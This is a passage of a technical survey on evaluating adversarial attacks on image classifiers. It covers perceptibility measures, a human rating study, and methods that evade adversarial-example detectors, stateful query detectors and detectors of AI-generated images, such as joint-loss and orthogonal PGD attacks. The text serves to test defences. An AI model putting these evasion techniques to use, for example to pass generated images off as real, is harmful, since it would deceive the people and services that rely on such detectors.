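Dai and colleagues argue that the fixed perturbation budget creates the apparent conflict between transferability and stealthiness. In their tests, PGD at 16/255 had an average attack success rate of 32%. A stronger attack can reach the same rate with a smaller budget, and its images may then look cleaner than PGD's.

They therefore ran attacks at budgets from 2/255 to 32/255 and plotted ASR against each visibility score. At equal ASR, the stronger attacks scored better on almost all measures. To reach an ASR of about 50%, MI-FGSM needed a budget of 22/255, while MDCSMEF, a version of the MEF attack with shrinking steps, needed only 6/255.

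The figures from Zhao and colleagues allow a partial check, because they also ran their attacks at 8/255 and excluded the surrogate from the success rates. The table compares PGD at the full budget with two stronger attacks at half that budget. NAA disrupts the internal features that matter most to the surrogate's decision. The four columns after the budget give the ASR on each victim, in per cent.

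| Attack | Budget | DenseNet-121 | VGG-19 | Inception v3 | ViT | PSNR (dB) | SSIM | LPIPS | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 16/255 | 79.6 | 72.7 | 43.6 | 21.2 | 28.1 | 0.714 | 0.175 | 33.8 |
| DIM | 8/255 | 91.6 | 92.6 | 46.4 | 20.7 | 33.4 | 0.864 | 0.062 | 35.8 |
| NAA | 8/255 | 82.7 | 79.6 | 59.9 | 28.4 | 32.0 | 0.837 | 0.078 | 54.4 |

With a perturbation budget of 8/255, half of PGD's 16/255, NAA fooled all four victim models more often than PGD did. DIM, also at 8/255, fooled three of them more often and the fourth about as often. Both attacks had much better per-image scores than PGD, which did better only on FID. These results support Dai and colleagues for NAA and DIM, but are inconclusive for weaker attacks such as MI-FGSM, which fooled every model less often at 8/255 than PGD did at 16/255.

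Dai and colleagues match attacks by their average ASR over seven victims and the surrogate, which Wang and colleagues' benchmark also includes in its average. PGD's average is 32%, but if it fools the surrogate on every image, its average on the seven victims alone is only 22%. Two attacks with the same overall average can therefore differ in how well they transfer if one fools the surrogate less often.

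Dai and colleagues also promote their own attack method, ST, which adds a penalty, λ‖δ‖∞, to existing attacks to discourage large changes in the perturbation δ. The largest change usually still reaches the limit, ε, but they suggest that the penalty helps by reducing the number of values at that limit, which cause visible speckle. Adding ST to MI-FGSM at 16/255 lowered LPIPS from 0.289 to 0.198 and raised the ASR slightly, from 42.9% to 44.2%. Across seven attacks, LPIPS fell by 17% on average.

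These gains are probably somewhat inflated. Dai and colleagues chose the penalty's strength separately for each attack, picking the value with the best visibility scores on the same 1,000 images they used for the final results. When they kept those settings but switched the surrogate to a vision transformer, the average LPIPS gain for three attacks fell from 12.2% to 7.1%. They did not test ST on people, and they acknowledge that their scores are only proxies for human perception. The argument for comparing attacks at equal ASR does not depend on ST.

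### Unrestricted attacks and a study of 346 people

Unrestricted attacks have no norm budget. They may recolour a wall or alter a photograph inside a generative model, changing many pixels by large amounts, provided the result looks natural and still shows the same object. Any claim that the change is imperceptible therefore depends entirely on how the images look. *Diffusion Models for Imperceptible and Transferable Adversarial Attack* (2023), which introduced DiffAttack, used FID to compare imperceptibility.

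In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues showed people images from six unrestricted attacks. SemAdv shifts the hue and saturation of the whole image, while cAdv and NCF recolour regions of it. DiffAttack, AdvPP and ACA use diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. The researchers ran each attack on 2,966 ImageNet photographs, aiming to make an adversarially trained ResNet-50 misclassify them. Fooling such a robust model may require larger changes than fooling an ordinary network, so the images may look worse than those in the attacks' original papers.

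The researchers invited 599 people through an online recruitment service and obtained 346 complete, valid sets of ratings, each covering a single attack. Participants first had to pass a colour-blindness test and pick out the altered image in at least five of six pairs. They then rated 106 images one at a time, from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). Fifty were original photographs, fifty were adversarial, and six were attention checks. Three of the checks were badly corrupted pictures that participants had to mark as modified, and three contained a written instruction to choose a particular answer. The researchers excluded anyone who failed two or more checks.

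The table gives the average ratings from people and from GPT-4o, a multimodal model that OpenAI released in 2024. "Flagged" is the share of adversarial images that GPT-4o rated negatively.

| Attack | ASR | People: originals | People: adversarial | Gap | GPT-4o: adversarial | GPT-4o: flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPP | 8.1% | 0.59 | −0.52 | 1.11 | 0.50 | 29% |
| ACA | 42.8% | 0.72 | −1.16 | 1.87 | −0.63 | 61% |
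| SemAdv | 14.2% | 0.92 | −1.06 | 1.98 | −0.91 | 89% |
| DiffAttack | 45.2% | 1.00 | −1.39 | 2.39 | −1.51 | 89% |
| cAdv | 30.8% | 0.92 | −1.67 | 2.59 | −1.41 | 90% |
| NCF | 92.2% | 1.03 | −1.69 | 2.72 | −1.50 | 95% |

People could tell that the images were altered in all six cases. AdvPP's changes were the hardest to notice, but participants saw only images on which an attack had succeeded. AdvPP succeeded on only about 240 images, which may have needed little change. NCF succeeded on about 2,700, so the two were not compared at equal attack success rates. ACA and DiffAttack had similar success rates, and ACA's changes were clearly harder to spot.

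The gap between the ratings of original and altered images matters more than the raw score, because participants in some experiments trusted the originals less. Those in the AdvPP and ACA experiments were less sure that unaltered photographs were real, and they took about 23 minutes, compared with 18 or 19 in the other experiments. SemAdv's images received a slightly higher raw rating than ACA's, but ACA had the smaller gap because its participants gave the originals lower ratings.

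### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

An attack should not be called imperceptible just because an ordinary significance test finds no significant difference between the two sets of ratings. Such a test starts from the assumption that there is no difference and checks whether the data contradict it. Data from a small or noisy study seldom will, so a poor study would make it easier to claim imperceptibility.

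Suppose a small study finds a gap of 0.5 with a standard error of 0.3. The difference is not significant at the 5% level, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.1 to 1.1, so the data are compatible with both no gap and one as large as AdvPP's. A much larger study might find a gap of 0.05 with a standard error of 0.02. That difference is significant but far too small to matter on a scale four points wide.

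An equivalence test starts from the opposite assumption, that the gap exceeds a stated tolerance, and accepts equivalence only if the data contradict that. Fazlija and colleagues set the tolerance at ±0.2, based on how much the average rating of the original photographs varied in simulations with smaller groups of participants. They used two one-sided tests, one to rule out a gap below −0.2 and one to rule out a gap above +0.2. At the 5% level, this is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between the two bounds. In the example, the large study passes and the small one fails.

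None of the six attacks passed the equivalence test. For each attack, the results ruled out a gap below −0.2, but the test against a gap above +0.2 gave a p-value of 1.000. A p-value that high means that a test in the opposite direction would have found the gap significantly larger than 0.2. This is stronger evidence that people noticed than the failure alone, since a tiny study would also fail an equivalence test.

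Passing would not guarantee that every image is inconspicuous either, because the test compares averages. Suppose the originals average 0.9, one adversarial image in 15 is so obvious that everyone rates it −2, and the rest are rated like the originals. The gap between the two averages is then about 0.19, which is within the tolerance. Testers should therefore also report the share of images that most participants identified as modified.

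### How automatic scores and GPT-4o compared with people

Fazlija and colleagues also ranked the six attacks on eight automatic measures and combined the rankings. NCF came first, although people found it the most obvious. AdvPP and ACA came last.

Differences in the number of images may explain part of this reversal. Seven of the eight measures compare whole sets, and one of them, a relative of FID, tends to give smaller sets worse scores. On that measure, NCF scored 147 with about 2,700 images, and AdvPP scored 1,865 with about 240. The kernel distance, whose usual estimator does not have this bias, ranked SemAdv first and AdvPP second, which is much closer to what people saw.

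Comparing image by image avoids that problem, but the automatic measures still did badly. Of 15 measures that compare an altered image with its original, TOPIQ agreed most consistently with people. But its correlation with their ratings rarely exceeded 0.3, and was near zero for cAdv, AdvPP and ACA. Noise in the ratings explains some of this, since ACA's images averaged only about two ratings each. AdvPP's images received about ten each, though, and the correlation was no better. These results concern unrestricted attacks, and the same measures may work better on pixel noise within a norm budget.

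GPT-4o rated each image separately on the same scale as the participants. It gave 96% of the originals a positive rating and flagged about nine in ten images from four of the attacks. But it flagged only 29% of AdvPP's images and on average rated them as more likely real than modified, whereas people rated them as modified. GPT-4o failed on the attack that people found hardest to spot, which is where a substitute for human judges would be most useful. Newer multimodal models need their own comparison with people.

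GPT-4o is still useful as a first screen because rating all 2,966 images would cost about $4.90, compared with about £215 for a human study. If it flags most of an attack's images, the tester can drop the claim of imperceptibility without paying participants, but if it flags few, the tester still needs a human study.

### Choosing a measure and a basis for comparison

A tester checking a claim that a defence is robust at a stated ε should keep perturbations within that limit, because it is part of the claim. The tester needs visibility scores only if they also claim that people would not notice the changes.

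To claim that one attack is less visible than another, the tester should run both at several budgets and compare their visibility where their attack success rates (ASRs) match. The ASR should cover only the victims, and the visibility scores for both attacks should come from the same photographs. The tester can instead fix a visibility score, such as LPIPS, and see which attack succeeds more often, which suits a defender who already knows how much distortion reviewers overlook. Either way, the tester should tune both attacks equally, on images kept out of the final test.

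The choice of measure depends on whether the observer can see the original image. SSIM and LPIPS compare an altered image with its original, much as a photographer does when checking a copy. A moderator who sees only the uploaded picture is closer to a participant in the rating study. It is sensible to report several measures, including at least one that the attack did not optimise. FID should not be the only measure reported, and any comparison that uses it needs image sets of equal size.

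A claim that people do not notice the changes requires a human study, especially for unrestricted attacks, where no norm provides even a rough limit. The tester should set the tolerance and the number of participants before collecting ratings.

The viewing conditions should resemble those a real attack would face. Fazlija and colleagues told participants to look for modifications, gave them unlimited time and made about half the images adversarial, which is a much stricter test of stealth than a quick glance. To find out whether a busy moderator would notice altered images, a tester should limit the viewing time and make such images rare.

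## Testing whether a perturbation evades a detector

An automatic detector usually gives each input a score and rejects the input if the score passes a threshold. An attacker must therefore make the classifier choose a wrong label without letting the detector's score pass that threshold. A detector's test results depend heavily on how much the attacker knows about the detector.

### What the attacker knows about the detector

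Carlini and Wagner distinguish three levels of attacker knowledge. A zero-knowledge attacker is unaware of the detector and attacks only the classifier. A limited-knowledge attacker knows what type of detector is in place and how the defender trained it, but has neither its parameters nor the exact training data. A perfect-knowledge attacker has the parameters as well.

They recommend starting with a strong zero-knowledge attack, which any useful detector should catch. If the detector misses it, the tester can stop, because better-informed attackers can use the same images. If the detector catches it, the tester moves to the perfect-knowledge attack. A detector that withstands an attacker with full information should also withstand one with less.

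The limited-knowledge test is worth running only on a detector that catches the oblivious attack but fails against the fully informed one. The tester trains a copy of the detector on different data, attacks the copy and checks whether the resulting images also evade the original.

This reasoning holds only if the tester ran the perfect-knowledge attack well. If that attack failed because its gradients were useless, a less informed attacker might still succeed with images computed on another model.

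### The L2 attack and its confidence setting

Carlini and Wagner used their own L2 attack, which has no fixed budget and minimises ‖x′ − x‖² + c·ℓ(x′). For a target label t, the loss is:

ℓ(x′) = max( max{Z(x′)ᵢ : i ≠ t} − Z(x′)ₜ , −κ )

Z stands for the logits, the raw scores a network computes for each label before it turns them into probabilities. If the highest-scoring other label has a logit of 7 and the target label has 4, the loss is 3, and the attack can lower it by reducing the difference between the two logits.

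The confidence parameter, κ, sets how far the target label's score must exceed the highest score among the other labels. With κ = 0, the loss stops falling once the two scores are equal, so the finished image lies only just across the boundary between the two labels. With κ = 5, the loss keeps falling until the target label's score is 5 higher, which usually takes a larger perturbation but makes the image more likely to transfer to another model.

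The attack uses binary search to find the constant c, which weights the loss against the distance. If c is too small, the label does not change, and if it is too large, the perturbation is bigger than necessary. The loss uses logits because probabilities can vary by several orders of magnitude, and when they do, no single value of c balances the two terms.

### Ten detectors

In 2017, Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from seven recent papers on MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs. One of the simplest retrains the classifier with an eleventh class for adversarial examples. On MNIST, it caught 98.5% of attacks made without knowledge of the detector and gave the correct digit for half of the rest.

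Carlini and Wagner then attacked the retrained network directly and succeeded every time. The mean L2 distance rose only 10%, from 2.05 on the unprotected network to 2.26.

Limited knowledge of the detector was also enough to evade it. Carlini and Wagner trained two copies of the detector on separate halves of the training data and attacked one copy to fool the other. They succeeded 98% of the time at a mean distance of 5.3. The same procedure also succeeded 98% of the time between two unprotected networks, at a distance of 5.1.

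Another detector is a separate network whose output, D(x), is positive when it flags an image. To attack it together with the classifier, Carlini and Wagner built a combined function, G. It keeps the classifier's ten logits and adds an eleventh for the class "adversarial":

G(x)₁₁ = (D(x) + 1) · maxᵢ Z(x)ᵢ

Suppose the classifier's largest logit is 8. If D(x) is 0.5, the eleventh logit is 12 and G labels the image "adversarial". If D(x) is −0.5, the eleventh logit is 4 and G keeps the classifier's label. As long as the largest logit is positive, an image that G assigns to one of the ten digits has also passed the detector. Carlini and Wagner ran the L2 attack on G as if it were an ordinary network, and the attack succeeded every time, at a mean distance of 2.31.

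The designers of these two detectors had not claimed that they would work on CIFAR-10. When Carlini and Wagner tested them on that dataset, the detectors wrongly flagged 40% of ordinary images when set to catch 70% of oblivious attacks.

The table gives the results for all ten detectors. Arrows go from the mean L2 distance without the detector to the mean with it, "FP" is the false positive rate, and a dash means that Carlini and Wagner reported no separate result.

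| What the detector uses | Oblivious attack | Attack designed for the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Extra class in the classifier | MNIST: 98.5% caught | MNIST: 2.05 → 2.26 |
| Separate network that sees the image | MNIST: 98% caught | MNIST: 2.05 → 2.31 |
| Separate network that sees the classifier's inner layers | CIFAR-10: 81% caught at 28% FP | CIFAR-10: 0.169 → 0.227 |
| Principal components of the image | Caught on MNIST only | Evades it on MNIST |
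| Classifier restricted to the leading principal components | – | MNIST: easier to fool than an ordinary convolutional network |
| Principal components of inner layers, in several stages | First stage: 62% at 37% FP on MNIST, 56% at 40% FP on CIFAR-10 | – |
| Statistical test on whole sets of images | No difference found | – |
| Density of the last hidden layer's outputs | Caught on MNIST only | MNIST: 2.05 → 3.81 |
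| Disagreement between randomised runs (dropout) | 75% caught on MNIST, 95% on CIFAR-10 | MNIST: 2.05 → 3.68; CIFAR-10: about five times larger, at 1.1 |
| Blurring before classification | 80% of low-confidence examples undone | No increase |

Several of these detectors performed better in their original papers because the attacks there were weaker. The network that takes inner-layer activations as input detects 99% of examples from simple attacks such as the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). The first stage of the multi-stage detector had caught 80% of an older attack's examples with no false positives. Against the L2 attack, its stages together wrongly flagged 92% of ordinary MNIST images and 98% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images, because the detector rejects an image if any stage rejects it.

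A detector can also succeed because of a quirk in the dataset. Principal components are the directions in which a set of images varies, ordered from most variation to least. On MNIST, adversarial examples differed from ordinary digits in the last components. Carlini and Wagner traced this difference to the border pixels, which are almost always exactly black in ordinary digits but have small nonzero values after an attack. The difference disappeared on CIFAR-10, whose photographs have no such border, so it is not a general sign of an attack.

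The density detector flags an image if the classifier's internal features look unlike those of training images with the same label. On CIFAR-10, 80% of the adversarial examples looked more typical to the detector than the originals did. On MNIST, the detector worked until Carlini and Wagner added a penalty for atypical features to the attack. The penalty fell to zero once an image was as typical as the median training image, so the attack did not try to make images more typical than that. The resulting images evaded the detector, but they were at a distance of 3.81 from the originals, where people begin to notice the changes.

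The dropout detector can look stronger than it is if a tester stops after the first adaptive attack. It runs the classifier many times, each time with a random part of the network switched off, and flags images on which the runs disagree. When Carlini and Wagner attacked it through a combined function like G, the detector still caught 60% of the examples. They found that its disagreement score depends on probabilities rather than logits, which again left no workable value of c. They then minimised the average loss over several fixed versions of the randomised network, and this attack succeeded 98% of the time.

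Carlini and Wagner considered dropout the only one of the ten detectors they had not completely broken, although the perturbations that evaded it on CIFAR-10 were still imperceptible. Their results show that properties researchers had taken for intrinsic marks of adversarial examples were often products of a particular attack or dataset. Because they tested only ten designs on two small datasets, the results cannot show that detection is impossible.

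### Scoring a detector

Accuracy is a poor measure of a detector. Suppose half the test images are adversarial. A detector that flags 20% of them and no ordinary images has an accuracy of 60%. A detector that flags 90% of the adversarial images and 70% of the ordinary ones has the same accuracy, but its false positives would make it impractical for almost anyone. Carlini and Wagner therefore ask for both the detection rate and the false positive rate, and suggest reporting at least the detection rate at a false positive rate of 1%.

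To measure the detection rate at a 1% false positive rate, the tester sets the threshold so that 1% of ordinary inputs exceed it, then counts how many attacked inputs do. The ordinary inputs used to set the threshold should not be reused in the final test. There must also be enough of them, because with only 100 ordinary images, a 1% rate depends on a single image.

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate against the false positive rate at every threshold. The area under the curve (AUROC) equals the probability that a randomly chosen attacked input scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one, counting ties as half. Perfect separation gives an area of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

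Two detectors with the same area under the ROC curve can catch very different shares of attacks at a usable threshold. Suppose detector A scores half of all attacked inputs above every ordinary input and the other half no differently from ordinary ones. Detector B scores half of all ordinary inputs below every attacked input and the other half no differently from attacked ones. Both have an area of 0.75. At a false positive rate of 1%, detector A catches about 50% of attacks and detector B catches 2%.

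An attack succeeds only if the adversarial example both fools the classifier and evades the detector, so none of these figures measures the attack's overall success rate. If 90% of attacked inputs fool the classifier and the detector flags 80% of those, the overall success rate is 0.9 × 0.2, or 18%.

Calculating how often an attack both fools the classifier and evades the detector requires the detection rate among the inputs that fooled the classifier. Suppose 90 of 100 attacked inputs fool the classifier and the detector flags 80 of the 100. If it flags all ten failed attempts, it flags 70 of the successful ones and misses 20. If it flags none of the failed attempts, it misses 10 of the successful ones. The tester should therefore check each input for both outcomes and count those that fool the classifier and evade the detector.

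A larger perturbation may fool the classifier more often but be easier to detect, so the attacker may do better with a smaller one. If a smaller perturbation budget in the same example fooled the classifier on only 60% of inputs, but the detector flagged just 10% of those, the joint success rate would be 54% instead of 18%. Testing at a single budget or confidence setting can therefore miss the attacker's best choice.

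### When attacks are rare

Researchers often test detectors on equal numbers of ordinary and adversarial images, but attacks on a real service may be rare. Suppose one input in 10,000 is an attack, and a detector catches 98% of attacks with a false positive rate of 5%. In a million inputs, it flags 98 of the 100 attacks and 49,995 of the 999,900 ordinary inputs, so only about 0.2% of the inputs it flags are attacks.

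| False positive rate | False alarms per million inputs | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 49,995 | 0.2% |
| 1% | 9,999 | 1% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 49% |

About half of a detector's alarms are real when its false positive rate is as low as the frequency of attacks. Even the 1% false positive rate recommended for comparing detectors may therefore be far too high for a working system. If 100 in every million inputs are attacks, raising the detection rate from 98% to 100% would add only two real alarms per million inputs.

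How much a false alarm matters depends on what the service does when the detector flags an image. A service that asks the user to upload another picture can tolerate more false alarms than one that closes the user's account or sends every flagged image to a reviewer.

### Detectors that compare queries

The detectors in the 2017 study look for signs of an attack in the images themselves. An attacker who cannot see the model's gradients often has to send it thousands of slightly different images, and a defender can look for that pattern instead. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) proposes a detector that compares each query with earlier ones from the same account and bans the account if they are too similar. An attacker with several accounts can continue the attack from another account.

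*Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) instead compares queries from all users. Storing and comparing every image would be too slow, so Blacklight reduces each one to a short fingerprint. It first rounds the pixel values coarsely, which removes most small changes. It then reads the image as one row of numbers and takes every run of 20 consecutive values. A CIFAR-10 image, with 3,072 values, has 3,053 such runs.

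Blacklight turns each run into a hash, a number that changes unpredictably if any value in the run changes. It mixes in a secret random value so that outsiders cannot compute the hashes, and keeps the 50 largest as the image's fingerprint. Changing one pixel value affects at most 20 of the 3,053 runs, so the fingerprints of two similar images usually have most of their hashes in common. Blacklight flags a query if its fingerprint shares more than 25 hashes with any stored fingerprint.

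Li and colleagues measured the share of attacks that Blacklight detected before they succeeded, and what they call coverage, the share of an attack's queries that it flagged. Blacklight detected every attack in their main tests, with a false positive rate below 0.1%. Its coverage was above 95% for every attack except Boundary, for which it ranged from 62% to 95%. Boundary starts from an image of another class and gradually moves towards the original.

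The share of attack queries a detector flags matters more when the attacker persists after being detected. The 2019 detector also detected the attacks in Li and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, but it flagged fewer than 2% of the attack queries. Attackers who continued after detection succeeded against it between 78% and 100% of the time. When Blacklight rejected every query it flagged, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries.

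Li and colleagues also tried to evade their own detector, Blacklight, by adding noise to the queries, rotating and shifting them, and making larger changes between one query and the next. Blacklight detected every attack that still found an adversarial example. They also simulated an attacker who pauses after each rejection until the system clears its stored fingerprints. With a daily reset, the fastest such attack would take about three years.

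These tests were too weak. Feng, Hooda and colleagues (2023), in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, pointed out that an attacker can learn about the detector's similarity test from its responses. Attacks that adapted to those responses raised success rates from near zero to almost 100% against Blacklight and three other query-sequence detectors. A stricter threshold more than quadrupled Blacklight's false positives and still failed to stop most of the attacks.

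In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023) derived upper limits on the detection rate for a broad class of stateful detectors and related them to the false positive rate. Lowering the similarity needed for an alarm catches more attacks, but also flags more ordinary users whose images happen to resemble each other.

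Later designs change what the detector compares or how it responds. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) proposes examining how the queries in a sequence relate to one another, since attack queries form an organised structure and ordinary ones cluster at random. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *AdvQDet*, trained an image encoder to give altered versions of the same picture similar features. When a query looks suspicious, their system can repeat its answer to the earlier, similar query, which gives the attacker no new information. They report a detection rate above 99% within five queries for seven standard attacks, and resistance to three kinds of adaptive attack.

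In *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, Lee, Fang and Chang (2026) address false alarms from harmless images that resemble each other. Blacklight, for example, often flags successive stills from a security camera because they share most of their background. Their detector first looks for similar queries, then checks whether the model's confidence in the original label shows a pattern over time. An attacker chooses each query based on earlier answers, so the confidence tends to drift. Lee et al. expect no such trend in camera stills.

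One study tested detectors on attack queries mixed with ordinary photographs and camera stills. It reports that, on ImageNet, Blacklight's default settings caught 91% of attack queries with a false positive rate of 42%. Settings tuned for accuracy removed the false positives but caught only 54%. The study's own detector caught almost all attack queries, with a false positive rate of 6%.

These false positive rates are hard to interpret. Lee and colleagues define both rates in this test as shares of the flagged queries, but two such shares would add up to 100%, and 91% and 42% do not. If the 42% is a share of flagged queries, it cannot be compared with the rate of less than 0.1% that Blacklight's designers report, which is a share of ordinary inputs. For example, if 42 of 100 flagged queries were harmless, the false positive rate would be 42% as a share of flagged queries, but 0.6% as a share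 of ordinary inputs if the stream contained 7,000 harmless queries.

In another test, which has clearer definitions, they built 100 sequences of 50 queries for each of three harmless types: random photographs, noisy copies of one image and camera stills. Their detector flagged none of these sequences, while Blacklight flagged every sequence of highly similar images. This is good evidence that a false positive rate measured on unrelated photographs can be far lower than the rate on a service that receives video stills.

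Lee and colleagues also report that their similarity check withstands the adaptive attack from Feng and colleagues. Blacklight's designers had reported success in their own adaptive tests too, so the claim needs independent testing. Detectors of this kind offer little protection against transfer attacks, because an attacker who computes an adversarial example on a surrogate may need to send only one query, which may resemble nothing in the detector's records.

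### Detectors of AI-generated images

Unlike a detector of adversarial examples, a detector of AI-generated images has to determine whether an image came from a generator, even if someone has altered it since. An attacker perturbs a generated image so that the detector labels it "real" instead of "generated", and there is no separate classifier to fool. This is an ordinary attack on a binary classifier, so its success does not show whether a detector of adversarial examples would have detected the perturbation.

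In *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples*, Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer (2026) tested three detectors of generated images. All three rely on the autoencoder inside many image generators, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. An autoencoder usually rebuilds images from its own generator more accurately than photographs, so a small reconstruction error suggests that an image is generated.

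AEROBLADE measures the reconstruction error with LPIPS. HFI subtracts the error on a blurred copy, which reduces the influence of plain backgrounds. RDD also compares the image with a rotated copy, because rotation makes generated images harder to reconstruct but has less effect on photographs.

Demchenko and colleagues used projected gradient descent (PGD) to increase the reconstruction error. One version of their attack moves the image's compact code away from its original value, and the other directly increases the LPIPS distance between the image and its reconstruction. They ran 20 steps at L∞ budgets from 1/255 to 10/255 on 300 images from three generators. They left the 100 real photographs unchanged, since someone passing off a generated image as real has no reason to alter them.

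The area under the ROC curve generally fell to 0.5 or below at a perturbation budget of 3/255 or 4/255. RDD was slightly more robust than the others. The attack did not require knowledge of which of the three detectors was in use, and it often worked even when the detector used a different autoencoder. Light JPEG compression weakened it a little, but perturbed images still tended to pass as real after compression or blurring.

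An area below 0.5 means that the perturbed images tend to have larger reconstruction errors than real photographs. A defender who expected this could also flag unusually large errors, and might catch some of these images. The attacker would then aim for a typical error instead, much as Carlini and Wagner stopped at the median when they attacked the density detector.

This attacker often has full access without breaking into anything, because anyone who makes an image with an openly available generator already has its autoencoder, and the detector works best when it uses the same one. The attack may work less well on images from proprietary generators, whose autoencoders are not public. The test also has too few real photographs to measure detection reliably at very low false positive rates.

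Demchenko and colleagues describe the perturbations as imperceptible, but their evidence comes from automatic scores. At a perturbation size of 3/255, structural similarity (SSIM) with the original was about 0.96 for both the attack on the compact code and the stronger attack on the reconstruction. LPIPS, for which lower is better, was about 0.24 for the first attack and 0.38 for the second, and they concede that the second is easier to see.

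One of their experiments bears on detecting the perturbation itself. The full version of RDD also measures how well the generator's denoising network can restore the image's compact code. On 100 Midjourney images, this extra score separated generated from real images little better than guessing when the images were unaltered, but it improved as the perturbation grew. The score made the full detector noticeably harder to evade with the attack on the compact code, but helped much less against the attack on the reconstruction.

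## Fooling a classifier and its detector at once

An attacker who faces both a classifier and a detector has to fool both within one perturbation budget. The usual approach is to add the two losses and run PGD on the sum. This often produces images that fool only one model, so a tester who tries no other attack will overrate the detector.

### Why a weighted sum often fails

For a targeted attack, the joint loss is:

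J(x′) = ℓ(x′) + λ · D(x′)

Here ℓ is the classifier's loss for the target label, D is the detector's score, and λ sets how much weight that score gets. The attacker lowers J, but a low J does not guarantee that the image fools both models. *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues, 2021) calls the typical failure "perturbation waste". For example, the attacker may have used part of the perturbation budget to push the image far below the detector's threshold, when just below was enough, while the classifier still labels it correctly.

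Suppose an image has only two pixel values. Moving in the direction (1, 0) does most to fool the classifier, and moving in the direction (−0.6, 0.8) does most to evade the detector. These are the gradients, with signs chosen so that following either one helps the attacker. The dot product of a small step with either gradient gives the step's progress towards the corresponding goal.

With equal weights, the step is (0.4, 0.8), which advances both goals by 0.4. If the attacker multiplies the classifier's gradient by 100, the step becomes (99.4, 0.8). Its dot product with the detector's gradient is −59.64 + 0.64 = −59, so the step makes the image easier to detect.

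In this example, any weight on the classifier between 0.6 and about 1.67 helps with both goals. If the classifier's gradient were 100 times longer, the range would be 0.006 to about 0.017. Gradient lengths differ between images and change during the search. Bryniarski and colleagues point out that a weight has to suit both the start and the end of the search, and that sometimes no single value does.

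The workable range can be narrow in practice too. *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks* (Carlini, 2020) attacks a detector whose designers had planted a weakness in the classifier. Ordinary attacks tend to find this weakness, and the detector flags any image whose internal features resemble those the weakness produces. Carlini found by trial that λ = 5 was too small and λ = 10 too large. At λ = 8, the joint loss lowered the detector's AUROC to 0.46, slightly worse than guessing. The designers had tried the same kind of joint loss and reported an AUROC of 0.76 against their strongest adaptive attacks, even with a much larger perturbation. Carlini could not explain why their attempt had failed.

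Some recent papers still add the classifier and detector terms without tuning their relative weight. *USAD* (2026) proposes a statistical detector and tests it with an attack that subtracts the detection statistic from the classifier's loss, with no adjustable weight. Such an attack may fail only because the two terms are on different scales.

### Following one gradient without undoing the other

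Bryniarski and colleagues removed the weight. In their selective method, the attacker checks the classifier's label before each step. If the label is not yet the target, the step follows only the classifier's gradient. Otherwise, it follows only the detector's gradient. *GeoDetect* (2026), which proposes a detector for models that process images and text, includes selective attacks of this kind in its tests.

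Alternating steps can still cancel each other out. In the example, a step of (1, 0) sets the attacker back by 0.6 on the detector, and a step along the detector's gradient then loses 0.6 on the classifier. The orthogonal method therefore removes the part of each step that affects the other model. With c for the classifier's gradient and d for the detector's, a step on the classifier is:

c − (c · d / ‖d‖²) d

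A step on the detector swaps c and d. In the example, c · d is −0.6 and d has length 1, so the step on the classifier is (1, 0) + 0.6 · (−0.6, 0.8) = (0.64, 0.48). Its dot product with the detector's gradient is −0.384 + 0.384 = 0, so the detector's loss is unchanged to first order. A large enough step can still change that loss, because the gradient varies from point to point. The step also makes less progress on the classifier, 0.64 instead of 1. If the two gradients pointed in exactly opposite directions, the subtraction would leave nothing and the attack would stall.

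The formula printed by Bryniarski and colleagues has the two gradients the wrong way round under the usual notation for projections. Implemented literally, it turns (1, 0) into (1.6, 0), which still makes the image easier to detect. Standard L∞ PGD keeps only the sign of each component, which would turn (0.64, 0.48) into (1, 1), no longer at right angles to the detector's gradient. A tester should check the dot product of the detector's gradient and the step the code actually takes.

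Carlini had already used an early version of the orthogonal attack on the planted-weakness detector, removing the detector's component only from steps on the classifier. It lowered the detector's AUROC from 0.46 to 0.02, and the detector caught none of the attacks at a false positive rate of 10%. He expected the simpler alternating version to do equally well with enough steps, so the main advantage of orthogonal steps is speed. Breaking the detector took him two and a half hours. The designers then added more randomness and layers to the detector, but Carlini did not test that version.

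### Four detectors, two budgets

Bryniarski and colleagues tested their methods on four published detectors:

- The honeypot detector is the planted-weakness design. The version they describe ignores a random sample of neurons.
- Dense Layer Analysis trains a second network to recognise attacks from the activations inside the classifier.
- The Sensitivity Inconsistency Detector compares the classifier's output with that of a second classifier, which sees a transformed version of the image.
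- The steganalysis detector looks for unusual relations between neighbouring pixels, a technique for finding messages hidden in pictures.

They tested the first three on CIFAR-10 and the steganalysis detector on ImageNet. An attack counted as successful only if the classifier gave a randomly chosen target label and the detector accepted the image. They tested each detector at false positive rates of 5% and 50%. The table gives success rates in per cent, with the orthogonal method before the slash and the selective method after it. The second column gives the success rate they attribute to the original paper.

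| Detector | Original | ε = 0.01, 5% false positives | ε = 0.01, 50% | ε = 0.031, 5% | ε = 0.031, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot | 2 | 100 / 99.8 | 93 / 50.5 | 100 / 99.6 | 92 / 62.8 |
| Dense Layer Analysis | at most 13 | 37.4 / 83 | 16.3 / 44.1 | 100 / 100 | 71.8 / 86.5 |
| Sensitivity Inconsistency | at most 9 | 93.1 / 91.1 | 76.6 / 49.1 | 100 / 100 | 98.4 / 88.6 |
| Steganalysis | 3 | 98.8 / – | 54 / – | 100 / – | 62 / – |

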